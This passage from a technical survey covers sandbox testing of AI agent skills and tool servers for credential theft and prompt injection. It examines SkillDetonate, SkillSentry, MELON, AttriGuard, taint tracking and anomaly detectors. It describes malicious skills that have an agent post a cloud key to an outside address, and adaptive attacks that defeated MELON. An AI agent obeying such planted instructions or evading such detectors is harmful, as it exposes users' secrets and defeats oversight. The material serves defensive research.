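Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on SkillJect, a benchmark of 150 malicious skills. It detected an average of 96.7% of them across their original, disguised and packed forms. On 50 harmless skills in the same three forms, it raised three false alarms in 150 tests, or 2%.

The paper also gives an average of 94.8%, which includes a fourth form of the malicious skills, disguised with another team's method, VulMask. SkillDetonate detected 89.3% of the skills in that form. The 94.8% average is probably a better guide to unfamiliar disguises than the higher one, since Ji and colleagues designed the other two disguises themselves. When the same agent and model were simply asked whether each skill was malicious, they detected an average of 56% across the four forms and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless skills.

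SkillDetonate detected 87.3% of the 622 real malicious skills that could run in the sandbox, averaged across their original, disguised and packed forms. In most of the misses, the test agent had not carried out the payload.

To measure what tainting contributes, the researchers switched it off, so that the system flagged skills by their final action alone, regardless of where the data had come from. Detection hardly changed, at 95.8%, but false alarms rose from 3 to 24 in 150 tests, or 16%. Nearly every malicious skill in the benchmark does something that looks suspicious, but so do many harmless ones. Without tainting, the system can't distinguish a skill that reads a key and separately contacts a website from one that sends the key there. In a marketplace where 5 skills in 1,000 are malicious, switching tainting off would raise false alarms from about 20 to about 160 per 1,000 skills. The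 test included only 50 different harmless skills, so the exact rates are uncertain, but an eightfold difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Tracing data into the model's context

The confidentiality rule misses printed tokens, the most common careless leak, because they enter the model's context without going to an unapproved address. SandScope, Tan and colleagues' auditing system for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, treats the context as somewhere secrets should not reach. A tool can leak secrets without being malicious. An attacker may control only the text that leads the agent to call the tool, which may then return more than it should.

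SandScope plants a different random value in each place a tool might read: environment variables, files and call arguments. It runs the tool, extracts the parts of the output that the model will see, and searches them for the planted values. It also searches for the beginning and end of each value separately, since error messages often show only part of a key, and tries three simple encodings.

In a test on 30 purpose-built programs, SandScope correctly flagged 16 and correctly cleared 12, missing two and raising no false alarms. The two it missed were meant to imitate malware contacting its controller. They returned nothing recognisable to the model, so searching the output could not detect them.

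Real tools were harder to run. The system completed a first scan of only 35 of 100 popular code repositories, mostly because the others failed to build or start. It then ran 33 of the 35 again with more calls, avoiding tools that looked destructive, and found planted values in the output of 12. One tool returned a planted environment variable to the model and could expose a real secret in the same way. Another repeated its own invalid input in an error message, which Tan and colleagues don't count as a vulnerability. The 12 repositories therefore still need to be examined, and fewer than 12 have a serious leak.

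The same runs showed network activity in nine repositories. In four of them, SandScope had found no tool whose description suggested a need for outside connections. This mismatch can result from an incomplete description or an error in SandScope's analysis of it, but it gives a tester a place to start investigating.

SandScope takes the idea of sources and destinations from taint tracking but does not follow the data between them. Tan and colleagues say that a match is evidence of a flow, but the lack of a match does not rule one out. If a tool encrypts, compresses or summarises a secret before returning it, the search will not find it.

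### Labels that spread too far

SkillDetonate's markers work for credentials because the agent rarely needs to understand a key to use it. They work poorly for documents, because an agent can't summarise a contract if it receives only #data1. To test an email assistant, for example, the tester has to let the model read the real text, or realistic fake text, and then decide which labels the model's output should have.

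The safe choice is to give the output every label found in the input. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) starts from this rule and notes that it may be too strict. Suppose an agent reads a confidential contract and then a public weather report, and the user asks only about the weather. The answer gets the contract's label even though it contains nothing from the contract. So does everything else the agent writes while the contract remains in its context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the end state "label explosion", in which every piece of data has every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

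Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how labels spread through teams of agents that pass information to one another. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly or when sensitive tools were confined to a few agents, but no arrangement stopped the spread completely. They conclude that such systems need declassification, a controlled way to remove a label when a release is acceptable. The simulation used no language models, so it shows how labels accumulate under the strict rule, not how agents behave. Labels that spread too far block work in a working system and cause false alarms in a testing sandbox, where a reviewer who sees too many will start to ignore them.

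A more precise method would label the output with only the inputs that the model used. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined prompts from thousands of open-source programs. These programs insert values, such as a user's question or a retrieved document, into a fixed template. Between 12% and 14% of the inserted values had no visible effect on the output. The strict rule is therefore right about most individual values, but its mistakes accumulate over a long session.

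Their tool reads the model's attention, the numbers that determine how strongly each position in a text draws on earlier positions. Because a model can read a passage without using it, Xu and colleagues trained the tool on labelled examples to recognise the attention patterns that indicate use. They set its threshold so that it would wrongly drop about 1% of the labels that belonged on the output. At that setting, it removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model.

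The 1% holds on average and only for prompts that resemble those used to set the threshold. An attacker can deliberately write text unlike them. The tool also needs the model's internal numbers, so with a closed model the tester has to run the same text through an open one instead. This worked about as well in the researchers' tests, which used open models treated as closed.

### Labels that paraphrase removes

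Tracking can also fail in the opposite direction, by losing the label on confidential text as it is reworded. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) calls this semantic laundering and gives the example of a note about a bug fix in the secret "Project Titan". One rewrite replaces the name with "flagship project", and the next leaves only "Improved login security". A tracker that looks for the project's name loses the label, although the final text still comes from the confidential note.

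Paraphrasing is a concern when the target is a medical record, a business plan or an email, but much less of one when the target is a credential. A key is useless to a thief unless every character can be recovered, so a payload can encode the key but can't reword it.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, an auditor for this kind of data that works from the log after the run. For each sensitive action, such as sending an email, NeuroTaint compares what the agent sent with everything the agent had read from untrusted sources. It looks first for exact matches, then for shared phrases. It then uses a small language model to turn texts into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings. It compares long documents in pieces, because a single stolen paragraph hardly affects the similarity score of a whole page.

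Comparing text misses some kinds of influence. An injected "policy" can make the agent forward a customer's message to a new address without any of the policy's wording appearing in the message. For these cases, the auditor gives a language model the agent's history with the suspect source replaced by neutral text, and asks it whether the agent would still have taken the action.

The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own. In half of them, data or influence passed from the source to the action. NeuroTaint missed 13 of these 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, an existing system that relies mainly on labels and on the path from one tool to another, missed 92 and raised 106. Most of FIDES's false alarms came from runs in which the agent had read an untrusted source and later used a sensitive tool, but nothing had passed between them. Ten of NeuroTaint's 13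 misses occurred because repeated paraphrasing or storage in memory had left too little resemblance between the source and the action for it to detect.

This large advantage appears only on the researchers' own benchmark. On two older collections of attacks, the two systems scored almost the same. Cai and colleagues explain that those collections record whether the agent did something unsafe, not where the data came from. That explanation is fair, but the main result still lacks outside confirmation.

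NeuroTaint found 37 of the 40 flows whose detection depended on what the agent would have done if the source had been replaced. It uses a model to predict this from a log. In a sandbox, the tester can instead remove the suspect text and run the agent again.

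## Comparing runs with and without the suspect text

Tracing a secret shows where it went, but not why the agent sent it there. Suppose the test agent opens the cloud key file while using the weather skill. It may be following the setup note, or it may be looking for the weather key and would open the file for any question about the weather. To find out, the tester does a control run, repeating the task from the same starting state without the suspect text. If the agent still opens the file, the skill probably isn't the cause.

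In a control run on an email or web page, the tester removes only the suspect passage. Control runs could also have settled the 237 doubtful cases in Chen and colleagues' study, in which skills leaked only after the testers supplied hostile content.

A control run shows which actions the skill caused, but not whether those actions were acceptable. The weather skill's request to its own weather service also appears only in the run with the skill, because an agent without it looks for the forecast elsewhere. The tester therefore needs a statement of what the skill may do as well as a control run.

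### Four runs for each suspicion

SkillSentry, which tailors its fake resources to each skill, combines control runs with such a statement. Li and colleagues call the statement a capability contract. SkillSentry derives the contract from the skill's description, the user's inputs and the rules of the organisation that will use the skill. The contract lists the resources, operations, destinations and output that the advertised task requires. A skill cannot widen its contract by requesting more permissions. The contract for the weather skill would cover reading the weather key, contacting the weather service and returning a forecast.

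The system then reads the skill's files and writes a test plan for each behaviour that might exceed the contract. Each plan gives the possible trigger, what the skill would then do, why that might exceed the contract and what evidence would show it had happened. Every element must cite something in the package, and a reviewing model discards any plan that the cited text doesn't support. For the weather skill, a plan would cite the setup note, the trigger would be a forecast request, and the evidence would be the cloud key arriving at a stand-in for the outside address.

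Next, the system prepares two environments. One contains only what the task requires, and the other also contains the smallest decoy that the plan needs, here a fake cloud key. It runs the task in both, with and without the skill, using the same agent, limits and starting state each time. For the weather skill, the four runs might look like this:

| | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
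| Ordinary environment | The agent finds a forecast on the web | The agent contacts the weather service and finds no cloud key |
| Environment with a fake cloud key | The agent finds a forecast on the web | The agent contacts the weather service, reads the cloud key and posts it to the outside address |

Within each environment, the system compares the run with the skill to a control run without it, and removes every completed effect that occurred in both with the same target, outcome and final state. In the example, the request to the weather service, which the contract covers, remains in both environments. The theft, which the contract does not cover, remains only in the environment with the decoy.

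A verifier then checks that each remaining effect was completed and that the cited files explain it. Failed commands don't count, and neither does the agent's own account of what it did. Truong-Le and colleagues were less strict and treated a blocked command as a sign of intent. The stricter rule prevents some false alarms, but a theft that fails because the attacker's server is down may not count unless the tester supplies a stand-in server.

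Finally, a "dual-use" review checks whether the advertised task needs the effect and whether the effect is suitably limited. For instance, it might clear a backup skill that reads every file in a folder. The review can withdraw certain findings but cannot add new ones.

The system has three verdicts, "unsafe", "no verified violation" and "unresolved". A skill is unresolved if the system could not test a behaviour it needed to test. Many evaluations lack this category and count such failures as good results. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) describes runs of a widely used benchmark that reported a 0% attack success rate when the server had rejected every request to the model. Li and colleagues don't report how many of their verdicts were unresolved, so the effect of those cases on their detection rates is unclear.

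In two of their cases, the verdict depends heavily on the contract. A skill called Mission Control advertised a read-only monitoring dashboard, but its setup script let every user of the machine write to a shared log folder. This happened only with the skill and contradicts its description, although it looks more like carelessness than theft. EmotionWise sent text to its advertised service for analysis, but also read local files and credentials and ran two shell commands. These extra actions occurred only with the skill. However, a skill that uses a paid service normally has to read its own key, so the difference between the runs doesn't prove wrongdoing. The verdict depends on whether the contract covers those particular reads.

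### How well SkillSentry performed

Li and colleagues compared SkillSentry with seven configurations of three scanners: Cisco's Skill Scanner, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, and Skill Vetter, a set of instructions for a language model that reads the whole package. The table shows the results for SkillSentry and the three configurations with the highest detection rates on two collections that contain both harmful and clean skills.

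| Scanner | SkillTrustBench: detected | SkillTrustBench: false positives | MalSkillBench: detected | MalSkillBench: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSentry | 96.12% | 4.15% | 94.74% | 2.33% |
| Skill Vetter, run by OpenClaw | 97.52% | 49.48% | 98.73% | 3.88% |
| Skill Vetter, run by Hermes | 96.96% | 42.85% | 97.62% | 9.15% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 97.03% | 53.68% | 96.15% | 38.78% |

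The benefit of running the skills depends heavily on the collection used for testing. On SkillTrustBench, SkillSentry detected about as many harmful skills as its competitors but raised less than a tenth as many false alarms. On MalSkillBench, a model that only read the files had a slightly better F1 score, 0.974 against SkillSentry's 0.964. On a third collection, which contains only harmful skills, SkillSentry detected 99.5% and the best competitor detected 89%.

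The researchers also tested four ways of disguising harmful skills. SkillSentry's average F1 score was 0.93, but its errors varied with the disguise. Among skills with a rearranged structure, it detected every harmful one but wrongly flagged 18% of the clean ones, apparently 9 out of 50. With another disguise, it raised no false alarms but detected only 76% of the harmful skills.

Li and colleagues removed the system's parts one at a time to find out what each contributes. Without the control runs, the average false-positive rate rose from 3.2% to 10%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the published percentages fit only about 25 harmful and 25 clean skills per collection, so 10% means about five false alarms. Detection also fell from 96% to 76% on SkillTrustBench, although control runs only remove findings, so dropping them shouldn't make the system miss more. The small sample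 was probably harder than the full collection, which would exaggerate the value of every part, including the planted resources. The largest reported effect, a false-positive rate of 34% without the verifier, seems to come from three false alarms among 13 clean skills.

When the system ran skills without first reading their files for suspicious behaviour, it detected 8% of the harmful skills on SkillTrustBench and 4% on MalSkillBench, because ordinary tasks rarely met the hidden conditions. SkillDetonate detected 87% of real malicious skills after running each one in a single session. This difference is too large to be explained by sampling error. It probably reflects the strict rule about completed effects as well as the kinds of skills tested, so none of these figures gives a general success rate for running skills without guidance.

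The system also averaged 94% when the same model designed the tests and judged the results, against 74% for mixed pairs. Li and colleagues say this is because both stages have to interpret the contract the same way. But a model that misreads the contract when designing a test may repeat the mistake when judging the result, and the four runs cannot correct that.

### Removing the user's request instead

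*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the comparison by keeping the suspect text and removing the user's request. If an agent still transfers money when nobody has asked it to do anything, the instruction must have come from something it read. MELON protects working agents, but a tester could make the same comparison in a sandbox.

MELON calls the model twice before each action. In the normal call, the model receives the user's request, the history and everything the tools have returned. In the masked call, it receives only what the tools returned, with a neutral request to summarise the text and carry out any instructions in it. If the two calls lead to similar actions, MELON raises an alarm.

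The two runs may not reach the injected task at the same time, because the normal run may work on the user's task first. MELON therefore stores every tool call from the masked run and compares each new call in the normal run with all of them. It compares calls by meaning, and for emails it compares only the recipients. It ignores the model's written replies, which differ even when both runs follow the same injection. When Zhu and colleagues included the replies in one test, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 17%.

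The MELON paper tests its defense on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, with 629 attack cases. With GPT-4o, MELON cut the average success rate across four kinds of attack from 16% to 0.24%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack from 80% to 68%. MELON wrongly stopped 9 of 97 harmless tasks (9.28%). In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page.

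Zhu and colleagues call these nine cases real security risks, which is reasonable for a web page that strangers can edit. But a skill contains outside instructions that the agent is meant to follow, so a masked run would probably repeat many of its legitimate steps. The method therefore suits emails and web pages better.

The researchers also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. Of these, 48 succeeded through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive, so there was no tool call to compare. In another ten, the normal run used information it already had while the masked run fetched it again, so their tool calls didn't match.

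The paper calls MELON "provable" because adding masked runs, each with a different neutral request, can in theory make errors as rare as the user likes. The proof assumes that the runs are independent and that each is right more often than wrong. But masked runs of one model on the same malicious text are hardly independent, and an attack written to defeat the method would fool most of them.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later found this weakness when it compared MELON with a rival defence, also called AttriGuard. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, MELON reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 17% to 0.3%, but with Llama 3.3 only from 15% to 10%. Zhu and colleagues' MELON paper had reported 1.3% for the same Llama model. The researchers then let an automated attacker revise its text using feedback from the defence. It defeated MELON in 82% of 61 cases within 200 attempts, and in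 90% within 500. It defeated AttriGuard in 6.6%. The researchers had an interest in showing that their own defence was better, but MELON's method also suggests that it has this weakness. An attacker can tell the agent to act only if the user has asked for a particular task, and the masked run will then do nothing.

AttriGuard keeps the user's request and uses a language model to rewrite commands in the untrusted text as descriptions. For example, "Send the report" becomes "The text says that someone should send the report." Rewriting the text is a milder control than deleting it because the agent keeps the facts it needs for its task. AttriGuard then asks the agent for its next action again and blocks the original action if the agent doesn't propose an equivalent one. *CausalArmor* (2026) instead removes one piece of untrusted text at a time to find the piece responsible. *AgentSentry* (2026)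 restores a saved state after a tool has returned new text and tests what causes the next action.

### Why a single record cannot settle the question

Noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982, is the requirement that secrets must not affect what an outsider can observe. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain why no single run can show whether a system meets it. An auditor can check a rule such as "never write to the network after reading a file" against the record of each run separately, but whether a run is acceptable under noninterference depends on what the system does in other runs. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty.

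If two runs of a system without randomness differ only in the secret and an outsider sees different outputs, this proves that the system leaks information and breaks the requirement. Matching outputs don't prove that the system is free of leaks, because an untested secret might still change what the outsider sees.

Randomness complicates the definition. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It can output 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a version of the requirement that considers only which outputs are possible. But if it chooses each option a third of the time, it outputs 1 in two thirds of runs when the secret is 1 and in one third when the secret is 0, so somebody who watches many runs will learn the secret. A test of a language model therefore has to compare how often each output occurs.

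Strict noninterference would also forbid much useful work. A request to a weather service should change when the user's key for that service changes, and an assistant that arranges meetings has to reveal when its user is free. *AgentSecBench* (2026) therefore adds a list of permitted flows to the definition. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) avoids the list by comparing the agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. Under this definition, an injection causes a leak only if it lets the attacker tell apart two values of a secret that they could not tell apart with any input to the imaginary agent.

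Dongol gives the example of an assistant that sends its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injected order to send the calendar reveals nothing that an ordinary meeting request wouldn't, so Dongol's definition doesn't count it as a leak, though it would count an injected order to include a password-reset code. SkillSentry could flag the calendar as a leak, because it compares runs of a single task and the control run might contain no meeting request. Dongol admits that an agent that obeys the calendar order has still done something its user didn't authorise. The definition covers only leaks, and only agents whose plan is fixed before they read untrusted text.

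### Changing only the planted secret

A test based on noninterference works even when nobody can read the stolen data. Suppose the weather skill sends an outside server a message with a field called "session". The field may be a harmless random number or the decoy cloud key in encrypted form. Searching the message for the decoy finds nothing in either case. The tester plants key A for two runs, replaces it with key B for two more and changes nothing else. The table shows shortened values of the field.

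| Run | Planted key | If the field hides the key | If the field is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 9c41 | 5d20 |
| 2 | A | 9c41 | b8f3 |
| 3 | B | e07b | 1a66 |
| 4 | B | e07b | 74ce |

The tester needs the repeated runs to tell whether the key influences the field. Run 1 alone doesn't show the field's purpose, and the field would change between runs 1 and 3 either way. If the field stays the same while the key does, and changes whenever the key changes, the key almost certainly influences it. The tester still has to decide whether the contract permits that influence.

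*Obfuscation-Resilient Privacy Leak Detection for Mobile Apps Through Differential Analysis* (Continella, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to 1,004 Android apps. Its tool, Agrigento, runs an app several times to learn its normal traffic, then changes one private value, such as the phone's identifier or location, and looks for traffic that the earlier runs don't explain. The tests showed that a popular advertising library scrambled the identifier with a random key and encrypted the result before sending it. Mathis, Avdiienko and colleagues built a similar tool, MutaFlow, which changes sensitive values inside Android programs and checks whether the values reaching outputs change too.

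Fresh randomness would make the library's message different on every run, like the last column of the table. Continella and colleagues therefore removed as much randomness as they could. Agrigento replays the clock times from the first run, gives the random-number functions a fixed starting value and replaces measurements such as free memory with constants. It also records what the app encrypts through Android's standard functions. It reports any remaining unexplained difference as a potential leak, so an app with its own random-number code causes a false alarm rather than a missed theft.

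The method can also detect leaks through an agent's choices. A payload could have the agent send a message to one of two harmless-looking addresses depending on the first character of the key, without including any part of the key in the message. Changing the key would reveal the dependence, but only if the two test keys differ in that character. *Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) uses such comparisons in training, rewarding an agent for behaving the same way whatever the secret is.

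### Differences caused by chance

A language model adds its own randomness because it normally picks each word by a weighted random draw, and one different word early on can lead to a different series of actions. Suppose the agent takes each of ten harmless actions, such as listing a folder or checking the time zone, in 20% of runs, with or without the skill. If the tester does one run with the skill and one without, each action has a 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% chance of appearing only in the run with the skill. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one such false difference is 1 − 0.84^10, or about 83%.

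Requiring an action to appear in all three runs with the skill and in none of three control runs reduces that chance to about 4%. But a payload that fires in 30% of runs would meet this requirement less than 3% of the time, so the requirement should depend on the action. An agent without the weather skill cannot know the outside address, so one message sending the key to that address is enough to establish the cause. Common actions, such as reading a settings file, need more runs.

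The tester can compare frequencies with a randomisation test, which Bounite and Iklassov use to compare attack success rates. Suppose the agent contacts a certain server in 8 of 10 runs with key A and in 2 of 10 with key B. If the key made no difference, the labels "A" and "B" would be arbitrary. The test therefore divides the 20 results into two groups of ten in every possible way and calculates the share of divisions in which the gap is at least as large as the real one. That share is 2.3%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the counts were 7 and 3, it would be 18%, and chance would remain a plausible explanation. With only three runs per key, the share is 10% even if the agent contacts the server in every run with one key and in none with the other.

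Reusing the same seed, the starting value of a random-number generator, repeats the same random draws and can reduce the number of runs needed. Testers can also set the model's temperature to 0, so that it always picks the most likely word, but neither setting guarantees identical runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), one model at temperature 0 attempted the same tasks ten times and solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of them each time. Bounite and Iklassov found that repeating identical runs on commercial servers changed 13.8% of the verdicts for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon.

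Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of this variation to other users. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. Because computers round after each step, a different order can slightly alter the result and occasionally change the chosen word. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also explains that a seed controls the random draws, but consistent arithmetic requires changes to the server. Testers who run an open model themselves can make those changes, though LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% with software that makes them. With a closed model, testers have to repeat runs under identical conditions to measure how much the results vary, and any real effect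 must exceed that variation.

A comparison between runs with and without a skill is inexact even if each run is perfectly repeatable, because the model receives different text in the two runs and the same random draws can produce different words. AttriGuard limits the resulting drift by copying the agent's actual past actions into the second run and asking only for the next action. Drift matters less when the tester changes only a key in a file, because the model's input stays the same until the agent reads the key or something that depends on it.

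A fixed seed can also hide the effect of tool order. Bounite and Iklassov ran a benchmark on servers that gave identical results every time, then changed a seed that set the order of the agent's tool list but had nothing to do with the model. For one agent, this changed up to 17% of the verdicts. Some models tend to choose the first tool they see. Sorting the list alphabetically didn't solve the problem, because the attackers' tools had capitalised names, which sorted before the others. Attack success was up to 19 points higher than with the list reversed. Installing a skill can also change an agent's tool list. Bounite and Iklassov recommend shuffling the list with recorded random keys and using the same keys on both sides of the comparison.

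## Rules, anomaly detectors and AI judges that give the verdict

After the control runs, the tester still has to judge the remaining events. It helps to have at least three verdicts: "malicious" for a record with good evidence of harm, "suspicious" for one that a person should examine, and "no finding" (which doesn't mean "safe") for the rest.

A shortened record of the weather skill might look like this:

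| Event | Recorder | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool log | The agent reads SKILL.md |
| 2 | Decrypting proxy | The agent requests the Oslo forecast from the weather service |
| 3 | File log | The agent opens the cloud key file |
| 4 | Tool log | The agent runs a command that posts the file to an outside address |
| 5 | Decrypting proxy | A message to that address contains the fake key |
| 6 | Transcript | The agent tells the user that it will rain in Oslo |

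The tester can check this record against fixed rules, compare it with records of normal runs, or ask a language model to read it.

### Rules over files, processes and traffic

A rule describes harmful behaviour in advance. Its input is the recorded events, and its output is an alarm if they meet all its conditions. In plain words, a rule for this theft could be:

```
IF    the agent, or a program it started, reads a credential file
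AND   the agent, or a program it started, later sends data out
AND   the destination is not on the approved list
THEN  raise an alarm: possible credential theft
```

Events 3 and 5 together meet these conditions, but neither would prove much alone. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* describes a tool that compared the declared behavior of 49,943 skills with the contents of their files. Its classifier attributed only 10% of file mismatches and 37% of network mismatches to hostile intent. These are predictions, because the tool doesn't run the skills. It found the most dangerous skills by looking for chains of steps, such as reading a file, encoding it and sending it.

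This rule, like a detector without taint tracking, would flag a harmless skill that reads a key and then contacts an unrelated website, unless the tester also requires the message to contain the decoy. Rules also miss attacks that nobody anticipated.

Rules about processes have a similar problem. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tests a rule meant to find unauthorised agents on company computers. The rule flags a program such as Python if it has an encrypted web connection and has started a command shell. The test includes "behavioural twins", which run the same scripts as agents but contact an ordinary service, such as a software registry, instead of a language model. The twins start the same processes and open the same kinds of connections, so the rule can't distinguish them from agents.

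SandyClaw, which Permiso Security launched in April 2026, is a commercial system built around rules. Permiso says SandyClaw records model and system events and applies four kinds of rules to them, along with some of the company's own. Sigma rules match entries in event logs, YARA rules match text or bytes in files, Snort rules match network traffic, and Nova rules match suspicious prompts. In the weather test, a Sigma rule could match the command in event 4, a Snort rule could match the message in event 5, and a Nova rule could match the setup note. A YARA rule would be more useful if the skill downloaded known malware.

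According to Permiso, SandyClaw gives a verdict and the full record behind it but no confidence score, so that security teams can check the evidence themselves. This suits an analyst examining one skill, but a marketplace with thousands of skills may want a score to decide which to review first. Permiso's claim that "nothing the skill does goes unobserved" covers, at best, what the skill does in that one run, and the announcement gives no error rates. The company criticises language models as judges because attackers can manipulate them, yet *Trust Me, Import This* reports that SandyClaw includes an analysis by a language model that the user chooses.

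Rules written for ordinary servers do poorly on agents. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 sessions of an agent, some with planted attacks. They applied the default rules of Falco, a popular open-source rule engine for Linux, and scored each session by how many different rules it matched. The AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless session, was about 0.57. Guessing would give 0.5.

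The same researchers also wrote a specific rule for each planted attack, such as a read of the credential file followed by a message to the fake attacker's address. They relied on these rules to label which attacks had taken effect. A tester can't write such a rule for an unknown attack, but can come close by using decoys, because the tester then knows exactly what there is to steal.

### Turning matches into a score

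A simple way to combine rules is to count how many match. Permiso Security's *Inside the OpenClaw Ecosystem* describes an earlier system that worked this way. It flagged a skill that matched five to eight rules and had supporting signs, while two matches without such signs were usually a false alarm. The company found another weather skill that stole credentials, get-weather-1.0.6, which also provided forecasts.

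Counting rule matches can mislead badly, though. Truong-Le and colleagues ran a large collection of public YARA rules on the files of 140 skills and found an average of 106 matches per harmless skill and 60 per malicious one. The rules mostly matched things that legitimate software also does.

For sandbox records, Truong-Le and colleagues instead weight each match by the quality of the evidence. A behaviour starts with 40, 70 or 100 points, depending on its severity, and the system multiplies this by a factor for the evidence. The weather skill's theft would start with 100 points, and the score would depend on the record:

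| Evidence of the theft | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent the key during the run | 100 × 1.00 | 100 |
| The agent skipped the step, but SKILL.md contains the instruction | 100 × 0.85 | 85 |
| The agent mentioned credential theft, but nothing in the skill's files supports this | 100 × 0.45, limited to 25 | 25 |

The second case is the one to expect in their sandbox, which keeps dangerous steps from running. The system then combines the scores for all the behaviours it found:

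total = min(100, highest score + 0.1 × sum of the other scores + bonus).

Independent pieces of evidence add a bonus of up to 15 points. A total of 35 or more counts as malicious. If the agent skipped the theft and the system also found a second behaviour worth 49 points, the total before any bonus would be 85 + 4.9 = 89.9. An unsupported mention of theft stays below 35 on its own, so a security skill isn't classed as malicious just because its documentation discusses attacks.

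The total is not a probability, so 85 points doesn't mean an 85% chance of malice. The researchers have not tested how much their results depend on the weights they chose.

### Learning what normal runs look like

An anomaly detector learns from records of normal runs and scores a new run by how far it departs from them, so it doesn't need a description of an attack. STIDE, an old method for system calls, splits the normal records into overlapping sequences of six calls and stores every sequence. It raises an alarm when a new run contains sequences it hasn't stored.

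Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, tested STIDE on an agent that did coding, office work, system operations and general assistance. Trained on normal runs of each kind of work, STIDE flagged all 55 attacks but also 58 of 60 new normal runs. The attacks changed the agent's own memory, instructions or settings and did not steal data. But the false alarms came from ordinary work, so a detector for theft would probably have the same problem. An agent may write a new script for each job or do the same job with a different command, and either can produce sequences that were not in the training runs.

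Another detector in the study measured each change to the agent's own files. For the size of a change, the score is

|size − average size| / standard deviation.

The detector calculates a similar score from the logarithm of the time since the previous change. It raises an alarm if the larger of the two scores is 2 or above. Suppose normal updates to a memory file add 200 bytes on average, with a standard deviation of 80. An update of 300 bytes scores 1.25 for size, which is too low to raise an alarm, while one of 500 bytes scores 3.75 and raises one.

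This detector flagged 10 of the 60 normal runs, or 7 when each kind of work had its own baseline. With separate baselines, it caught 20 of the 23 attacks it could judge, but could not judge the other 32.

Long runs give anomaly detectors more chances to raise a false alarm. If a measurement follows a bell curve, a detector that flags values more than two standard deviations from the average will flag about 4.6% of normal values. A harmless run with 20 independent measurements then has a 61% chance of setting off at least one alarm.

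*AegisUI* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct harmless data from agents, on the theory that it will reconstruct unfamiliar data badly. The researchers set the threshold for reconstruction error so that 5% of the harmless training examples exceeded it. The false-positive rate should also be about 5% on similar data, but it could be higher on a new kind of task, which can produce very different data. The tester can raise the threshold to reduce false positives, but will then miss more attacks.

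Tool calls give a shorter record than system calls. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) turns past runs of coding agents into a map of states and the steps between them. It scores a new run on features such as steps that aren't on the map, unusual endings and too many loops. These scores predicted which runs would fail with an AUROC of 0.75 on one collection of runs and 0.65 on another. Attacks could be harder to recognise than failures, because a payload may use ordinary tools. The weather skill's theft, for example, consists of reading a file and sending a web request.

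Detectors work better when they can see the text an agent reads and sends. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors on labelled harmless and attacked sessions. With only the tool names, reply lengths and a code number for the arguments, the AUROC was 0.64. With the text of the arguments and replies, the best detector reached 0.975, caught 93% of attacks and wrongly flagged 7% of harmless sessions. On a second collection of sessions with subtler attacks, the same kind of detector caught 64% of attacks and wrongly flagged 27% of harmless sessions.

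Even the better result may be too high. All the attacked sessions in the first collection came from one language model, while the harmless ones came from eight, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise that model's style. Zavrak ruled out another source of error by testing on tasks absent from the training data. Without this precaution, the weakest result rose from 0.64 to 0.90, because the detector had learned which tools went with which task.

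King and colleagues also trained detectors, and their data help explain the false alarms. Even on the system-call measurements that best separated harmless sessions from malicious ones, typical sessions of both kinds looked alike, and only the extremes differed. An unusually busy harmless task can therefore resemble an attack. Detectors can also learn patterns specific to the agent's software. When the researchers switched to a different agent, one detector's AUROC was only 0.66, largely because it relied on a count of temporary files that the original agent always created.

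An anomaly detector run on the weather skill would probably flag event 3, because agents don't normally open a cloud key file to answer a question about the weather. But it could also flag event 2 if no earlier run had contacted that weather service. A tester has no record of an unknown skill's normal behaviour, and any useful new skill will do things that earlier runs didn't. Anomaly scores are therefore better for deciding which records a person should read first than for giving a verdict. They may work better for an update to a known skill, since runs of the old version provide a baseline.

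### Language models as judges

A language model can read the record together with the skill's description and recognise that a forecast doesn't require a cloud key, even if nobody has written a rule about it or collected normal runs. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) compares a Llama model with two conventional monitoring tools on ordinary computer logs. The model found 45 of 51 anomalies and wrongly flagged 2 of 24 normal cases. The tools found 16 and 13 anomalies, with one false alarm between them.

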